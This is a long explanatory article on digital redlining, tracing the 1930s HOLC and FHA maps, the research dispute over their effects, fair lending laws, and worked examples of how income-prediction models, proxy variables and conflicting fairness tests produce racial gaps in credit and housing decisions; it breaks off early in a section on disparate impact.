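# Digital redlining: how predicted income and similar scores steer access to housing and credit

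## From redlining maps to credit scores

A renter pays a fee to apply for an apartment. The landlord sends the renter's details to a screening company, whose software combines a credit record, past eviction filings and a few other items into one score, say 580. The landlord requires at least 600 and rejects the renter. Nobody asked about race, and the software has no field for it. But if Black applicants in that city have lower scores on average than white applicants, for reasons that go back decades, a cut-off of 600 turns away a larger share of them at every building that uses it.

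Redlining means refusing or limiting credit or housing services in an area because of who lives there. Digital redlining is the automated use of data in ways that produce a similar pattern of exclusion. People also apply the term to other practices, such as internet providers skipping poor districts, but its use in housing and credit is closest to the original meaning.

A few terms recur in almost every argument about digital redlining. A score is a number that predicts something about a person, such as their income or whether they will default on a loan or miss rent. Businesses use it to rank or approve people. The threshold is the cut-off between approval and refusal, 600 in the example. A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex or disability, that the law forbids discriminating on. A proxy is a variable that carries information about a protected characteristic and can stand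 in for it. In the United States, a home address is the classic proxy for race because cities are so segregated.

According to Hillier (2003), in *Redlining and the Homeowners' Loan Corporation*, community groups in Chicago's Austin neighborhood coined the word "redlining" in the late 1960s, after lenders and insurers admitted to drawing literal red lines around areas they would not serve. Around 2000, critics began to call the computerized version "weblining". *Weblining*, BusinessWeek's cover story from April 2000, opens with the example of Sanwa Bank, where service representatives saw a letter grade on screen as soon as they entered a customer's name. Customers with a C, whose accounts earned the bank little, were unlikely to get the $20 fee on a bounced check waived.

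People mostly used the term "weblining" to complain about prices and service. A 2002 encyclopedia of e-commerce already used "digital redlining" more narrowly, for data-driven schemes that perpetuate the advantages of privileged groups. Chris Gilliard, a privacy scholar who taught at a Detroit community college, later popularized the term. Some of Gilliard's early examples came from education, where community colleges blocked web content that research universities left open to their students. Gilliard's definition is correspondingly broad, covering any technology practice, policy or investment decision that serves to "enforce class boundaries and discriminate against specific groups".

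### Two federal agencies and their grades

The federal government entered the home mortgage market during the Depression through two agencies that later writers often confused. Congress created the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in June 1933 to rescue borrowers who had fallen behind through no fault of their own. HOLC bought about a million loans from lenders, refinanced them on easier terms, and stopped lending in June 1936. In September 1935, when roughly 90 percent of that lending was done, its staff began to survey cities, partly to judge the risks of the mortgages it now held. Over the next five years, they mapped more than 200 cities and graded residential areas A (green), B (blue), C (yellow) or D (red).

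The grades drew on the opinions of local real estate professionals. *The HOLC Maps* (Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues, 2023) reports that 19 realtors in Cleveland helped with the inspections and with 189 written area descriptions. The survey form asked about the "infiltration" of Black or foreign families as well as about the housing. Race sometimes decided an area's color. *The Effects of the 1930s HOLC "Redlining" Maps* (Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, 2021) reproduces an entry in which surveyors wrote that a red area in Tacoma, Washington, might have rated a "low yellow" if not for its Black residents and "low class Foreign families". In nine of the ten largest cities, over 95 percent of Black homeowners lived in D areas. Even so, most people in D areas were white, including 92 percent of the homeowners.

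The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which Congress created in 1934, insured loans from private lenders rather than lending money itself. In return, it required lower interest rates, smaller down payments and longer terms. Insurance also made loans easy to resell, so lenders had good reason to build their business around what the FHA would accept. By 1949 the agency insured the mortgages on a third of newly built homes.

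The Federal Housing Administration's *Underwriting Manual* set out which applications the agency would accept, and parts of the 1938 edition look much like the specification of a modern score. An examiner marked each feature of an application from 1 to 5, and each feature carried a weight. For a commercial borrower, such as a builder, the weights were 15 for management, 20 for motivation, 30 for financial condition and 35 for earning prospects, for a total of 100. Marks of 4, 3, 5 and 4 out of 5 gave 12 + 12 + 30 + 28 = 82 points. A mark in the "Reject" column for any feature meant a recommendation to turn the application down, regardless of the total.

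The FHA rated locations on a separate grid, which scored race directly rather than through a proxy. One feature, "Protection from Adverse Influences", carried 20 points, and valuators were told not to hesitate to reject a location with little or no such protection. Hills, parks and wide roads counted in a location's favor because they kept out business uses, "lower class occupancy, and inharmonious racial groups". Valuators also had to search the surrounding area for "incompatible racial and social groups" and predict how likely those groups were to move in. In another passage, included in the American Social History Project's *A Government Guide to Redlining*, the agency recommended that new subdivisions carry deed covenants, lasting at least 25 to 30 years, against occupancy "except by the race for which they are intended".

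### The dispute over the maps

For a long time, most historians treated the HOLC maps as the source of redlining. Kenneth Jackson had found the maps in the National Archives, and in *Crabgrass Frontier* (1985) he argued that the FHA and private banks obtained copies and used them in lending decisions. Hillier complains that later writers mostly repeated this claim without testing it.

Aaronson, Hartley and Mazumder, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, make the best statistical case that the maps caused lasting harm. They matched digitized maps of 149 cities to census records from 1910 to 2010. D areas were already poorer and had more Black residents than C areas before the maps were drawn, so the economists compared only strips a quarter of a mile wide on either side of each border. Even in these strips, the Black share of residents in 1930 was already 6.2 percentage points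 higher on the D side. To account for this, they laid a grid over each city, used the grid lines as comparison borders, and weighted those lines so that they showed nearly the same gap (5.3 points in 1930) and the same earlier trend.

After that the two sets of borders parted. By 1970 the gap was 11.3 points along the real borders and −0.7 points along the comparison ones. Taking away the small difference that existed in 1930 gives the estimated effect of the maps:

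(11.3 − (−0.7)) − (6.2 − 5.3) = 12.0 − 0.9 = 11.1 percentage points

The standard error is 3.1 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 17 points. By 2010 the estimate had fallen to about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. House values followed a similar course. They were about 16 percent lower on the D side in 1930, about 27 percent lower in 1980 and less than 3 percent lower in 2010.

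Yellow (C-grade) areas suffered too. Almost no Black families lived in B or C areas in 1930, but by 1970 the Black share of residents differed by more than 8 percentage points across the borders between them. The damage to home ownership along these borders was also larger and lasted longer than along the borders of red areas.

Surveyors may have drawn their lines where neighborhoods were about to diverge anyway, so Aaronson and colleagues tested the maps' effect in two ways. First, they looked at borders that seem almost arbitrary, such as a street a surveyor picked to close off a shape. On the half of the D–C borders that their model rated least likely to exist, the gap grew from 0.7 points in 1930 to 9.1 points in 1970. Second, they used HOLC's population cutoff, as it mapped only cities of 40,000 people or more. Home ownership, house values and rents fell in cities just above the cutoff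 relative to cities just below it. Overall, they attribute less than half of the gap between D and C areas to the maps: 15 to 30 percent for Black population share and home ownership from 1950 to 1980, and 40 percent for house values.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that HOLC's maps influenced lending decisions. Hillier found that HOLC's parent agency made only 50 to 60 copies of each map and had a policy of giving none to private firms, while several hundred lenders operated in Philadelphia alone. Some lenders had already been avoiding Black areas for years without HOLC's maps. By 1932, the Mortgage Conference of New York was circulating its own block-level maps for that purpose.

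Hillier also examined Philadelphia mortgages from 1938 to 1950, using a random sample of 500 properties across the city and every property in four small areas where three or more grades met. A property's grade had no consistent relation to the number of mortgages on it. Lenders charged higher interest rates in red areas, significantly so in four of the five samples, but they still made loans there.

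If HOLC's maps did not steer lenders, the FHA may have. Direct evidence was hard to get because the FHA had destroyed its rating maps and its records of loan locations. For *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021), Fishback, Rose and colleagues instead searched county land records and found over 16,000 loans that HOLC made or the FHA insured in three cities up to April 1940. They then looked up the borrowers in the census.

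| City | Black share of homeowners, 1930 | Black share of HOLC borrowers | FHA-insured loans found | Of these, to Black borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baltimore | 4% | about 10% | 3,540 | 25 |
| Peoria | 1.5% | 1.3% | 556 | 0 |
| Greensboro | 22.9% | 21.5% | 238 | 1 |

Only 66 to 78 percent of the FHA borrowers could be matched to a census entry, so the last column may be slightly low, but only a very large error would change the conclusion. Of Greensboro's roughly 1,300 Black homeowners in 1940, one was found to have an FHA loan.

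Eleven of the Baltimore exceptions were in Morgan Park, a neighborhood that Morgan College had developed for Black residents. It had newer suburban houses and well-off owners, and its covenants barred white occupants, so it met the manual's standard of racial separation. The loan records suggest that the 1938 manual's guidance on race was enough to influence lending, although skeptics have pointed out that it took up only about a page and a quarter of more than 500 pages.

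The FHA's loans followed the same pattern before and after HOLC mapped these three cities in 1937 or 1938. The FHA had begun insuring loans on a large scale in early 1935. *Revisiting How Two Federal Housing Agencies Propagated Redlining in the 1930s* (2022), a later Chicago Fed policy brief, concludes that the FHA's red lines were probably far more damaging than HOLC's. Fishback, Rose and colleagues (2022) are slightly more guarded in the journal version of the loan study, which kept the study's title. They describe the ways HOLC's maps could have affected lending as "likely quite limited".

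Fishback, LaVoice and colleagues tested whether the surveyors gave Black areas lower grades because they were Black. They built an index of economic distress from census data such as rents, house prices and occupations, leaving out race. Among districts graded D, those with a Black share above 15 percent were worse off on this index than the rest. Racial downgrading should have produced the opposite, because relatively prosperous Black districts would also have received a D.

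They did find an unusual cluster of Black households just inside the red borders, which suggests that surveyors sometimes drew a line to include them. Moving every border 100 meters inward would have put 19.8 percent of the Black households in D areas into C areas. Moving only the excess households in the cluster would have done so for 2.8 percent, though the article's summary gives the range as 4 to 20 percent. The comparison of districts uses averages, so it doesn't rule out cases like Tacoma, where race decided the grade of a borderline area.

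Fishback and colleagues also object that the border method's comparison lines are a fair test only if the surveyors knew nothing useful beyond what the census recorded. If local realtors could see that two adjoining areas were diverging, the gap would have opened even without a map. This objection is serious for the headline estimate, weaker for the near-arbitrary borders, and weakest for the 40,000 cut-off. The cut-off did not depend on anyone's forecast, although that comparison covers only smaller cities.

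The two sides may disagree less than they appear to. Aaronson and colleagues accept that wherever an FHA line and a HOLC line coincided, their estimate is the sum of both effects. In Chicago, where a copy of the FHA's map survives, about 82 percent of the population lived in areas with the same grade on both maps, so the FHA could account for most of an 11-point gap along a HOLC border. Neither side doubts that redlining happened. In *One Agency's Maps Are Known for Documenting Redlining*, a 2025 article for the University of Pennsylvania's health economics institute (Penn LDI), Hillier calls redlining real and harmful, and describes the HOLC maps as "merely a proxy" for racist practices across government and business.

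If the grades mostly described real conditions, that reflects better on the mapmakers but is more troubling for scoring, because it means accurate grades still helped perpetuate discrimination. Discrimination in jobs, schooling and housing had confined Black families to the poorest districts. Surveyors recorded those districts as poor risks, which gave lenders a respectable reason to avoid them.

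### Four statutes

Congress addressed the problem in four laws over nine years. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 banned discrimination in the sale, rental and financing of housing based on race, color, religion or national origin. Congress later added sex, disability and family status. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applied to all kinds of lending, but at first it banned discrimination based only on sex and marital status. A 1976 amendment added race, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance.

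The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to report where they lend. Congress passed it in response to a campaign by community groups led by the Chicago organizer Gale Cincotta. Since 1990 the reports have also included applicants' race and income, and much of the research on lending gaps depends on them. The Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 requires regulators to examine whether a bank serves the credit needs of the whole area where it does business, including poor neighborhoods.

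Many of the gaps that Aaronson and colleagues measured began to shrink after 1970. They think the new laws may have helped, but they cannot separate the effect of the laws from other changes in American cities at the time.

### The score replaces the loan officer

Congress had restricted what lenders could consider but had not told them how to decide. In the 1970s that was still largely up to a loan officer, who read the file, often met the applicant and judged the person's character. Lenders could already buy an alternative, the scorecard, from a company that the engineer Bill Fair and the mathematician Earl Isaac had founded in 1956. To build a scorecard, an analyst takes a large set of old loans, finds which traits went with repayment and gives each trait points according to how strong the link was. A new applicant's score is the sum of their points. A scorecard resembles the FHA's grid,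 but its weights come from repayment records instead of an official's opinion.

Federal regulators gave credit scoring some encouragement. In Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, they distinguished "judgmental" systems from "empirically derived" ones and gave lenders using the latter more freedom in a few respects, such as considering an applicant's age.

In 1989 Fair, Isaac and Company introduced a general-purpose score, now known as FICO, computed from the files of the national credit bureaus. Lenders no longer needed their own scorecards, because they could buy a score, on a scale that now runs from 300 to 850, for nearly anyone with enough credit history. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy a large part of the country's mortgages from lenders, recommended the use of credit scores and released automated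 underwriting programs. These take in the application, the credit report and the details of the property, and within minutes recommend either approving the loan or sending it to a person for review. Lenders adopted the programs because they could sell the loans that passed, which was much the same reason their predecessors had followed the FHA manual.

Landlords made the same shift, mostly by paying outside vendors for tenant screening, which checks an applicant's credit, evictions and criminal record. Some businesses also use predicted income, which a model estimates from other data about a person, without any pay records.

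Credit scoring gave loan officers who disliked Black applicants fewer chances to act on it, because the formula had no entry for race. This reduced the room for disparate treatment, or intentional discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. The FHA's location grid was an especially clear example of disparate treatment.

Disparate impact means unjustified harm to a protected group from a neutral rule, whatever the intent. A formula can cause such harm as easily as a person can, or more easily, because it applies the same rule to everyone. The landlord with the threshold of 600 has treated nobody differently because of race, so a rejected applicant would normally have to challenge the threshold by arguing disparate impact. That claim has its own legal test for what counts as "unjustified", and the federal rules on it changed in 2026.

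## How a score sorts people by group without using race

A landlord's cut-off of 600 is the same for everyone, so any difference between groups must come from the score. This can happen even if the people who built the score meant no harm and made no mistakes. Predicted income is a useful example because simple arithmetic is enough to produce a large gap.

### Stated, verified and predicted income

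A business can take an applicant's word for their income, verify it or estimate it. Verified income comes from pay stubs, tax forms or an employer's payroll records. The industry usually calls predicted income "estimated" or "modeled" income. Some companies sell both verified and predicted income. Equifax, one of the three big US credit bureaus, offers estimates and has also launched a service that gives card issuers an applicant's employer and annual income. According to PYMNTS's *Equifax Launches Employment and Income Data Alongside Credit Reports*, an Equifax executive promoted that service as a way to decide on "facts, not estimates".

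American credit reports don't list income, so the bureaus infer it. Experian's *Assess ability to pay with greater confidence* describes one model of total income, built with data from tax returns, and another of wages, built with data from the W-2 forms that employers issue. Once built, the models need only a person's credit data. TransUnion (2025) reported that the most predictive inputs to a prototype for the British market included a person's debts and credit limits, the number and type of their accounts, the age of the oldest account, and the number of addresses they had held. Equifax's *Smarter Income Estimation. Faster, Frictionless Decisions* advertises a model that adds "alternative data" to the credit file and uses gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees.

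These models are better at ranking people by income than at estimating exactly how much each person earns. TransUnion reported that its prototype ranked people successfully, but was more cautious about its accuracy to the pound. TransUnion (2026) tells lenders that its British product does not attempt to predict "a precise £ value".

American credit card rules explicitly allow such estimates. Under the Credit CARD Act of 2009, a card issuer must consider whether a customer can afford the minimum payments before it opens an account or raises a limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes the detailed rules, known as Regulation Z. The CFPB's *§ 1026.51 Ability to Pay* allows an issuer to rely on the income an applicant states, without further inquiry, or on any "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound model" that gives a reasonable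 estimate. Michel (2011), in *Credit CARD Act of 2009*, wrote on the blog of Experian, a credit bureau, that the company was already developing two income models in response to the new rules.

Income estimates are most useful to a bank when it has not asked the customer anything. Banks often raise limits on existing accounts unprompted. The CFPB's *Consumer Credit Card Market Report* (2015) found that large issuers did so more than 50 million times in 2013 and 2014. The number of increases granted each year equaled about 28 percent of active accounts at banks that used modeled income for this purpose, compared with about 5 percent at other banks. In 2013, those other banks turned down nearly four accounts for lack of income information for every one whose limit they raised. Several commenters blamed the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks and had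 restricted their use of modeled income. The OCC's handbook for examiners, *Credit Card Lending*, now lists an income estimator among the ways to meet the ability-to-pay rule.

The amount of income seems to matter much less than having a figure on file. In *Income and the CARD Act's Ability-to-pay Rule*, Fulford and Stavins (2024) followed card accounts at five large banks from 2015 to 2019 and found that nearly all credit limits were far below what the rule allowed. Of customers who reported a higher income, 31 percent got a limit increase of at least $100 in the same month, but so did 19 percent of those who reported a lower one. An income estimate that is off by a few thousand dollars may therefore do little harm to someone who already has a card.

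An income estimate can do more harm before anyone applies. In prescreening, a bank gives a credit bureau its criteria, the bureau picks out the people whose files meet them, and the bank sends those people offers. Equifax and Experian both market their income estimates for choosing whom to approach. A recipient still has to apply, and the CFPB's *What is a prescreened credit card offer?* explains that the bank can then check whether they meet additional criteria, such as sufficient income. Someone whose estimate falls below the bank's minimum never gets an offer, so they have no refusal to contest.

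Landlords commonly apply a fixed ratio of income to rent. TransUnion says the industry standard is a gross monthly income of at least three times the rent. Its SmartMove service for landlords also estimates applicants' incomes. According to TransUnion SmartMove's *Does your applicant make as much as they say?*, the model uses how much people spend, how much they pay toward their balances and what types of balances they carry. If the estimate is lower than the applicant's stated income, the service recommends asking for proof.

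### A worked example

Suppose a landlord goes further and approves or refuses applicants on the estimate alone. TransUnion SmartMove's *Tenant Frequently Asked Questions* says that a landlord can't use TransUnion's estimate as a reason to decline anyone. Suppose also that a simplified model has only two inputs, a signal about the person's own income (drawn from spending, for instance) with a weight of 0.6 and the mean income of their neighborhood with a weight of 0.4. Experian's *Efficient, Real-time Income Validation* describes the company's models as based solely on the credit report, so they would not include a neighborhood mean as such, but other inputs can bring in similar information less visibly.

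Two people apply for an apartment that rents for $1,600 a month. Three times the rent is $4,800 a month, or $57,600 a year. Both applicants earn $60,000, and the signal about each applicant's own income happens to be exactly right.

| | Applicant from richer area | Applicant from poorer area |
|---|---|---|
| True income | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Neighborhood mean | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Calculation | 0.6 × 60,000 + 0.4 × 80,000 | 0.6 × 60,000 + 0.4 × 40,000 |
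| Predicted income | $68,000 | $52,000 |
| Decision at $57,600 | Approved | Refused |

Now suppose that 70 percent of one racial group and 30 percent of another live in the richer area. Among people who earn exactly $60,000, the landlord approves 70 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second. The usual measure of such a gap is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by the highest approval rate of any group. Here it is 30 / 70 = 0.43. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact, and analysts often apply that threshold to credit and housing.

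Adverse impact ratios usually cover all applicants, so they also reflect real differences in income. This ratio compares people with the same income, so the whole gap comes from the prediction. An applicant from the richer area needs a signal of $42,667 to get a predicted income of $57,600, while an applicant from the poorer area needs a signal of $69,333.

The size of the gap also depends on the threshold. The landlord would approve both applicants at a rent of $1,400 and refuse both at $1,900. They get different answers only at rents between about $1,444 and $1,889, so the same model can look harmless in one building and very unequal in another.

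The 70 and 30 percent figures are invented, but people with equal incomes often do live in unequal neighborhoods. *Position* (Saxena, Horn and colleagues, 2024) cites a finding by the sociologist Patrick Sharkey. A Black family that earns $100,000 or more typically has a neighborhood about as disadvantaged as that of an average white family on $30,000 or less.

### Why the weighting reduces error

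It may seem that the model's builder should just have left the neighborhood out. If the signal about a person's own income were always right, that would be correct, and the best weight for it would be 1. In practice the signal is noisy. Someone may spend little because they are saving, or spend a lot because a relative is ill. When the signal is unreliable, it helps to know what people nearby earn, and statistics gives a formula for how far to trust each piece of information. The best weight for the person's own signal is

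w = V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of true incomes within a neighborhood and N is the variance of the noise in the signal. Say that incomes within each neighborhood have a standard deviation of $20,000 and the noise has one of $16,330. Squaring these gives V = 400 million and N = 267 million, so w = 400 / 667 = 0.6, the weight in the example. With this weight the typical error (the root mean square) is about $12,650. Using the signal alone would leave it at $16,330. The neighborhood mean removes almost a quarter of the error.

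The predictions are also right on average. Among people with a predicted income of $52,000 in either area, true incomes average $52,000. But among people who actually earn $60,000, predictions average $68,000 in the richer area and $52,000 in the poorer one. A tenant who earns $60,000 has good reason to care more about this second comparison, which someone building the model for the lowest average error has no reason to check.

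Noise makes the gap smaller than 70 to 30, because some people in the poorer area have signals that are too high and some in the richer area have signals that are too low. If the errors follow a bell curve, the landlord approves about 86 percent of the $60,000 earners in the richer area and 28 percent of those in the poorer one. The approval rates for the two racial groups are then about 68 and 46 percent, and the adverse impact ratio is 0.67. The ratio of 0.43 is the extreme case, in which everyone's signal is exact but the model still gives it a weight of only 0.6.

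### Ordinary variables that add up to race

A careful builder might leave addresses out of a score because they are an obvious proxy for race, but several less obvious variables can together act as a proxy too. Suppose half of all applicants belong to group A and half to group B, and three traits, such as frequent moves, a prepaid phone and no mortgage, each occur in 20 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B. One trait is a weak clue, since an applicant known only to have that trait has a 67 percent chance of belonging to group B. If the traits occur independently within each group, the odds that an applicant with all three belongs to group B are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent.

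Lawyers and computer scientists call it "redundant encoding" when a variable predicts both something the business may legitimately want to know, such as default, and membership in a protected group. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which details such as a person's type of computer and the structure of their email name predicted loan repayment better than traditional credit scores. Each of these details was also correlated with race, sex or age. Sandy and colleagues are also wary of the frequency of address changes, which can have predictive value without a clear business purpose. TransUnion found that the number of addresses was among the inputs most predictive of income in Britain.

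A model can use such a combination without anyone having chosen it. Gradient boosting tests combinations of variables and keeps those that improve the forecast. A combination that distinguishes group B will improve the forecast whenever that group's default rate is higher for reasons the other variables don't capture.

The same thing happens in a simple scorecard with fixed points for each trait. If a model leaves out something that affects default, the variables correlated with it take on part of its effect. Suppose that each recent move adds 1 percentage point to a person's risk of default. Among people with the same number of moves, group B's risk is 6 points higher, perhaps because their families have less savings to help in an emergency. And each extra move goes with a 20-point higher chance of belonging to group B. A linear model that leaves out both race and family savings will give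 each move a coefficient of

1 + (6 × 0.2) = 2.2 percentage points

More than half of the penalty for moving reflects a difference between the groups. The penalty applies to everyone who moves often, but people in group B move more often.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan 2025) describes an extreme case in which an invented bank's divorced customers default more often. The law forbids the bank to refuse people for being divorced, so its model uses changes of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. Each of these variables explains half the variation in the likelihood of default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, both variables lose all their predictive power, because they had predicted default only by indicating who was divorced.

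A useful test is therefore to add the protected characteristic to the model and see how the other coefficients change. The result is rarely clear-cut in real data. In the earlier example, the coefficient on moves would fall only from 2.2 to 1, because moving has some effect of its own. Most proxies give some information about risk and some about group, so people can disagree about whether a particular variable belongs in a score.

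### Choosing what to predict

Every score needs a target, the outcome the model is trained to predict. In lending, the target is fairly well settled. FinRegLab's *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem* (2025) defines credit risk as the likelihood of default if the lender grants the loan. According to the OCC's handbook, lenders' definitions of a "bad" account vary, but the term usually means an account more than 60 or 90 days past due. Whether a borrower is 90 days late is a matter of record and doesn't depend much on the lender's opinion of them.

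A landlord wants to know whether a tenant will pay rent, but landlords' payment records are mostly private. Eviction cases leave a public court record, so some vendors judge their scores by how well they predict evictions. TransUnion SmartMove, in its *Property Owners Frequently Asked Questions*, advertises a tenant score that it says "predicts evictions 15% more often" than a typical credit score among the lowest-scoring 20 percent.

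An eviction is filed when a tenant falls behind on rent, or otherwise breaks the lease, and the landlord decides to go to court. Suppose two sets of buildings each have 1,000 tenants, 100 of whom fall behind on rent. The owners of the first set usually agree to a payment plan and file against only 30, while the owners of the second set file against 60. A model that predicts filings perfectly will rate tenants in the second set as twice as risky, because their filing rate is 6 percent instead of 3, even though they are just as likely to pay. If Black tenants live disproportionately in buildings whose owners are quick to file, their scores will be lower for that reason alone. Collecting more data won't help, since it only improves the prediction of filings, not of whether tenants will pay.

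Marketing models are often built to predict profit. The OCC's handbook describes banks that use models during prescreening to find people who are likely to respond and to bring in more income by "revolving their balances", which means carrying debt from month to month and paying interest. It warns that response and revenue scores generally rise with a borrower's risk. A person with a low credit score can therefore rank high on the list for an expensive card. Such a score may steer a group toward worse terms without refusing anyone.

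### People missing from the data

A lender learns whether someone repays only if it makes the loan. Its records can't show how refused applicants would have done, yet it will use its new model to score people like them. The OCC's handbook says scoring assumes that the people a bank scores in future will not behave very differently from those whose records it used to build the model. If earlier decisions disproportionately excluded a group, the assumption fails for that group.

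The resulting error can go in either direction. Suppose loan officers used to approve almost everyone from the richer area, but only people with ten years in the same job from the poorer one. The few borrowers from the poorer area would have excellent repayment records, and a model trained on them might rate the area too favorably. A lack of examples can cause the opposite error. If 9,500 past borrowers came from one area and 500 from the other, the weights that fit best overall will be close to those that suit the 9,500. A sign of reliability found mainly among the 500, such as a long record of paying rent in cash, will hardly count.

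Lenders can try to estimate whether the applicants they refused would have repaid, but these estimates usually rest on the same incomplete records. A better way is to lend to some of them and see whether they repay. The OCC's handbook gives the example of a bank that sends out 1,000 offers, including 50 to people with two recent 60-day delinquencies, whom it would normally exclude. The bank then compares the two groups of customers. It can take up to 18 months to reach a valid conclusion, and the bank bears any extra losses in the meantime.

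Refusals also change the data used by the next model. Someone who can't get a card has fewer accounts, lower total limits and a shorter credit history. TransUnion's prototype estimates income from facts like these, so the person's predicted income may fall or stay low even if their pay has risen. They may then miss out on more offers and end up with a thin file that many lenders find hard to score. Fulford and Stavins cite two earlier studies which found that Black and Hispanic consumers were less likely to receive credit card offers.

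It is unclear how strong this loop is. For people who already have cards, the effect of income is probably weak, because the size of an income change had little effect on credit limits at the five banks. Fulford and Stavins found that the ability-to-pay rule restricted lending only to people with very low incomes or assets, or none they could document. An income estimate could therefore matter most when someone applies for a first card, especially if they have no pay stubs.

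One rejection by a landlord can lead to another in a similar way. If better landlords reject a family because of an old eviction filing, the family may have to rent from one who files often, which raises its chance of another filing. Screening companies can make the process quick and uniform. The Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group, explains in its *Response to Tenant Screening RFI* (2023) that its members may apply a landlord's own criteria to a score and return a recommendation. Applicants could once hope that the next landlord would judge a bad record differently, but if many landlords in a city set similar criteria, most will reject an applicant for the same record.

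### Why deleting race or ZIP code rarely helps

Removing race from the score, the most natural remedy, has mostly been done already, and the scores in every example so far sort people by group without it. Saxena and colleagues call this approach "fairness through unawareness" and consider it insufficient, because many other variables in historical data carry the same patterns.

Removing ZIP codes works in the simple model of predicted income. Without the neighborhood mean, the landlord would approve about 56 percent of the $60,000 earners in each group, and the adverse impact ratio would be 1, but the typical error would rise from $12,650 back to $16,330. That model had only one variable that carried information about location. In a model with dozens, the others still supply much of that information after one is removed. If the builder deletes one of the three traits that together pointed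 to group B with 89 percent probability, the other two still point to it with 80 percent probability. Their coefficients will usually grow as well, for the same reason that the penalty for moving grew when the model left out race and savings.

Deleting a proxy also discards information unrelated to race. Saxena and colleagues give the example of local crime rates, which a mortgage lender may legitimately want to consider and which a ZIP code partly captures. Fagan proposes removing a proxy whenever the model would be just as accurate without it. The imaginary bank does this by replacing its two variables with a history of military service, which is unrelated to marital status and predicts default equally well. Fagan concedes that a bank is unlikely to find such a substitute. If marital status strongly predicts default, another variable that predicts default just as well is probably correlated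 with marital status.

Leaving out race also makes the results hard to check. Mortgage lenders must report applicants' race, but the law generally bars other lenders from collecting it, so outsiders have to rely on where people live. Sandy and colleagues did this for about 500,000 consumers in North Carolina, comparing their scores on VantageScore, a rival to FICO, with the racial makeup of their ZIP codes.

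Courts have not always accepted such comparisons. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), the plaintiff showed a federal court in Georgia a chart of the Atlanta ZIP codes that Amoco's scoring system rated low. The larger an area's non-white share, the fewer credit applications Amoco accepted. The court held that this did not establish even an initial case of discrimination. One weakness of the method is that the people who apply for credit may differ from their neighbors. Sandy and colleagues try to address this by also using the racial makeup of each area's mortgage applicants. Another weakness, as Saxena and colleagues point out, is that the same individual records can show different patterns when an analyst groups them into larger areas or draws the boundaries elsewhere.

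### When two reasonable tests of fairness conflict

Even with race data, the right target and a complete set of past applicants, people could disagree about whether a score is fair. One common test is calibration, which requires that about 10 percent of the people with a predicted risk of 10 percent default in each group. Another is equal error rates, which requires that the lender refuse the same share of people who would have repaid, and approve the same share of people who would have defaulted, in each group.

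A score can't meet both of these seemingly minimal requirements if the groups' base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group would default, unless it predicts perfectly. Researchers proved this in 2016, during a controversy over risk scores in criminal courts. For example, a lender scores 1,000 applicants from each of two groups as either low risk, with a 10 percent chance of default, or high risk, with a 40 percent chance, and refuses everyone scored as high risk. The score is calibrated because these percentages hold in both groups.

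| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk, approved | 800 | 500 |
| High risk, refused | 200 | 500 |
| Would default (base rate) | 160 (16%) | 250 (25%) |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 120 of 840 (14%) | 300 of 750 (40%) |
| Approved, among those who would default | 80 of 160 (50%) | 50 of 250 (20%) |

A reliable borrower in group B is almost three times as likely to be turned away as one in group A. The lender uses the same threshold for everyone, and in both groups 60 percent of the people rated high-risk would have repaid. The difference arises because a larger share of group B is rated high-risk.

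The general relationship is

share of good payers refused = p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v × c

where p is the group's base rate of default, v is the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, and c is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender refuses. For group B this gives 0.25 / 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.40, as in the table. If v and c are the same for both groups but p is not, then the left-hand side can't be the same either. The exception is a perfect score, where v = 1 and the lender refuses no good payers at all.

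The lender could try to fix this by approving some of the high-risk applicants in group B. To lower the share of good payers it refuses in group B to group A's 14 percent, it would have to approve about 321 of these applicants at random, and about 129 of them would default. It would then treat people with the same score differently according to their race, which is disparate treatment. The other error rate would differ between the groups, since the lender would approve 71 percent of would-be defaulters in group B and 50 percent in group A.

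A third possible standard is equal approval rates, which the adverse impact ratio measures. The lender approves 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B, a ratio of 0.63. A defender of the score will point to its calibration, while a critic will point to the 300 reliable borrowers in group B whom the lender refused. They can disagree about whether the lender did anything wrong even if they accept every number in the table.

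This reasoning takes the base rates as given, but they come from the same records as the scores. A tenant score could be perfectly calibrated to eviction filings, correctly predicting rates of 3 and 6 percent for the two sets of buildings, even though tenants in both fell behind on rent equally often.

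## The case for judging scores by their effects

Civil-rights groups, consumer lawyers and many state attorneys general think disparate impact should count as illegal discrimination even when nobody intended it. Courts applied this theory to housing long before landlords began buying scores. Supporters argue that scoring has made the theory more necessary because a score leaves little of the evidence that lawyers normally use to prove intent.

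### Why intent is hard to find in a model

In an ordinary discrimination case, a lawyer looks for a person who treated someone worse because of race, such as a loan officer who wrote a careless email or a rental agent who told a Black couple that an apartment was taken, then showed it to a white couple an hour later. A model has no motives, and the people who built it may never have thought about race. In the earlier scorecard example, no employee chose the extra penalty for moving. Christine Webber, a lawyer for tenants quoted in ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement*, argues that the data an algorithm uses can have "the same effect as if you told it to discriminate intentionally".

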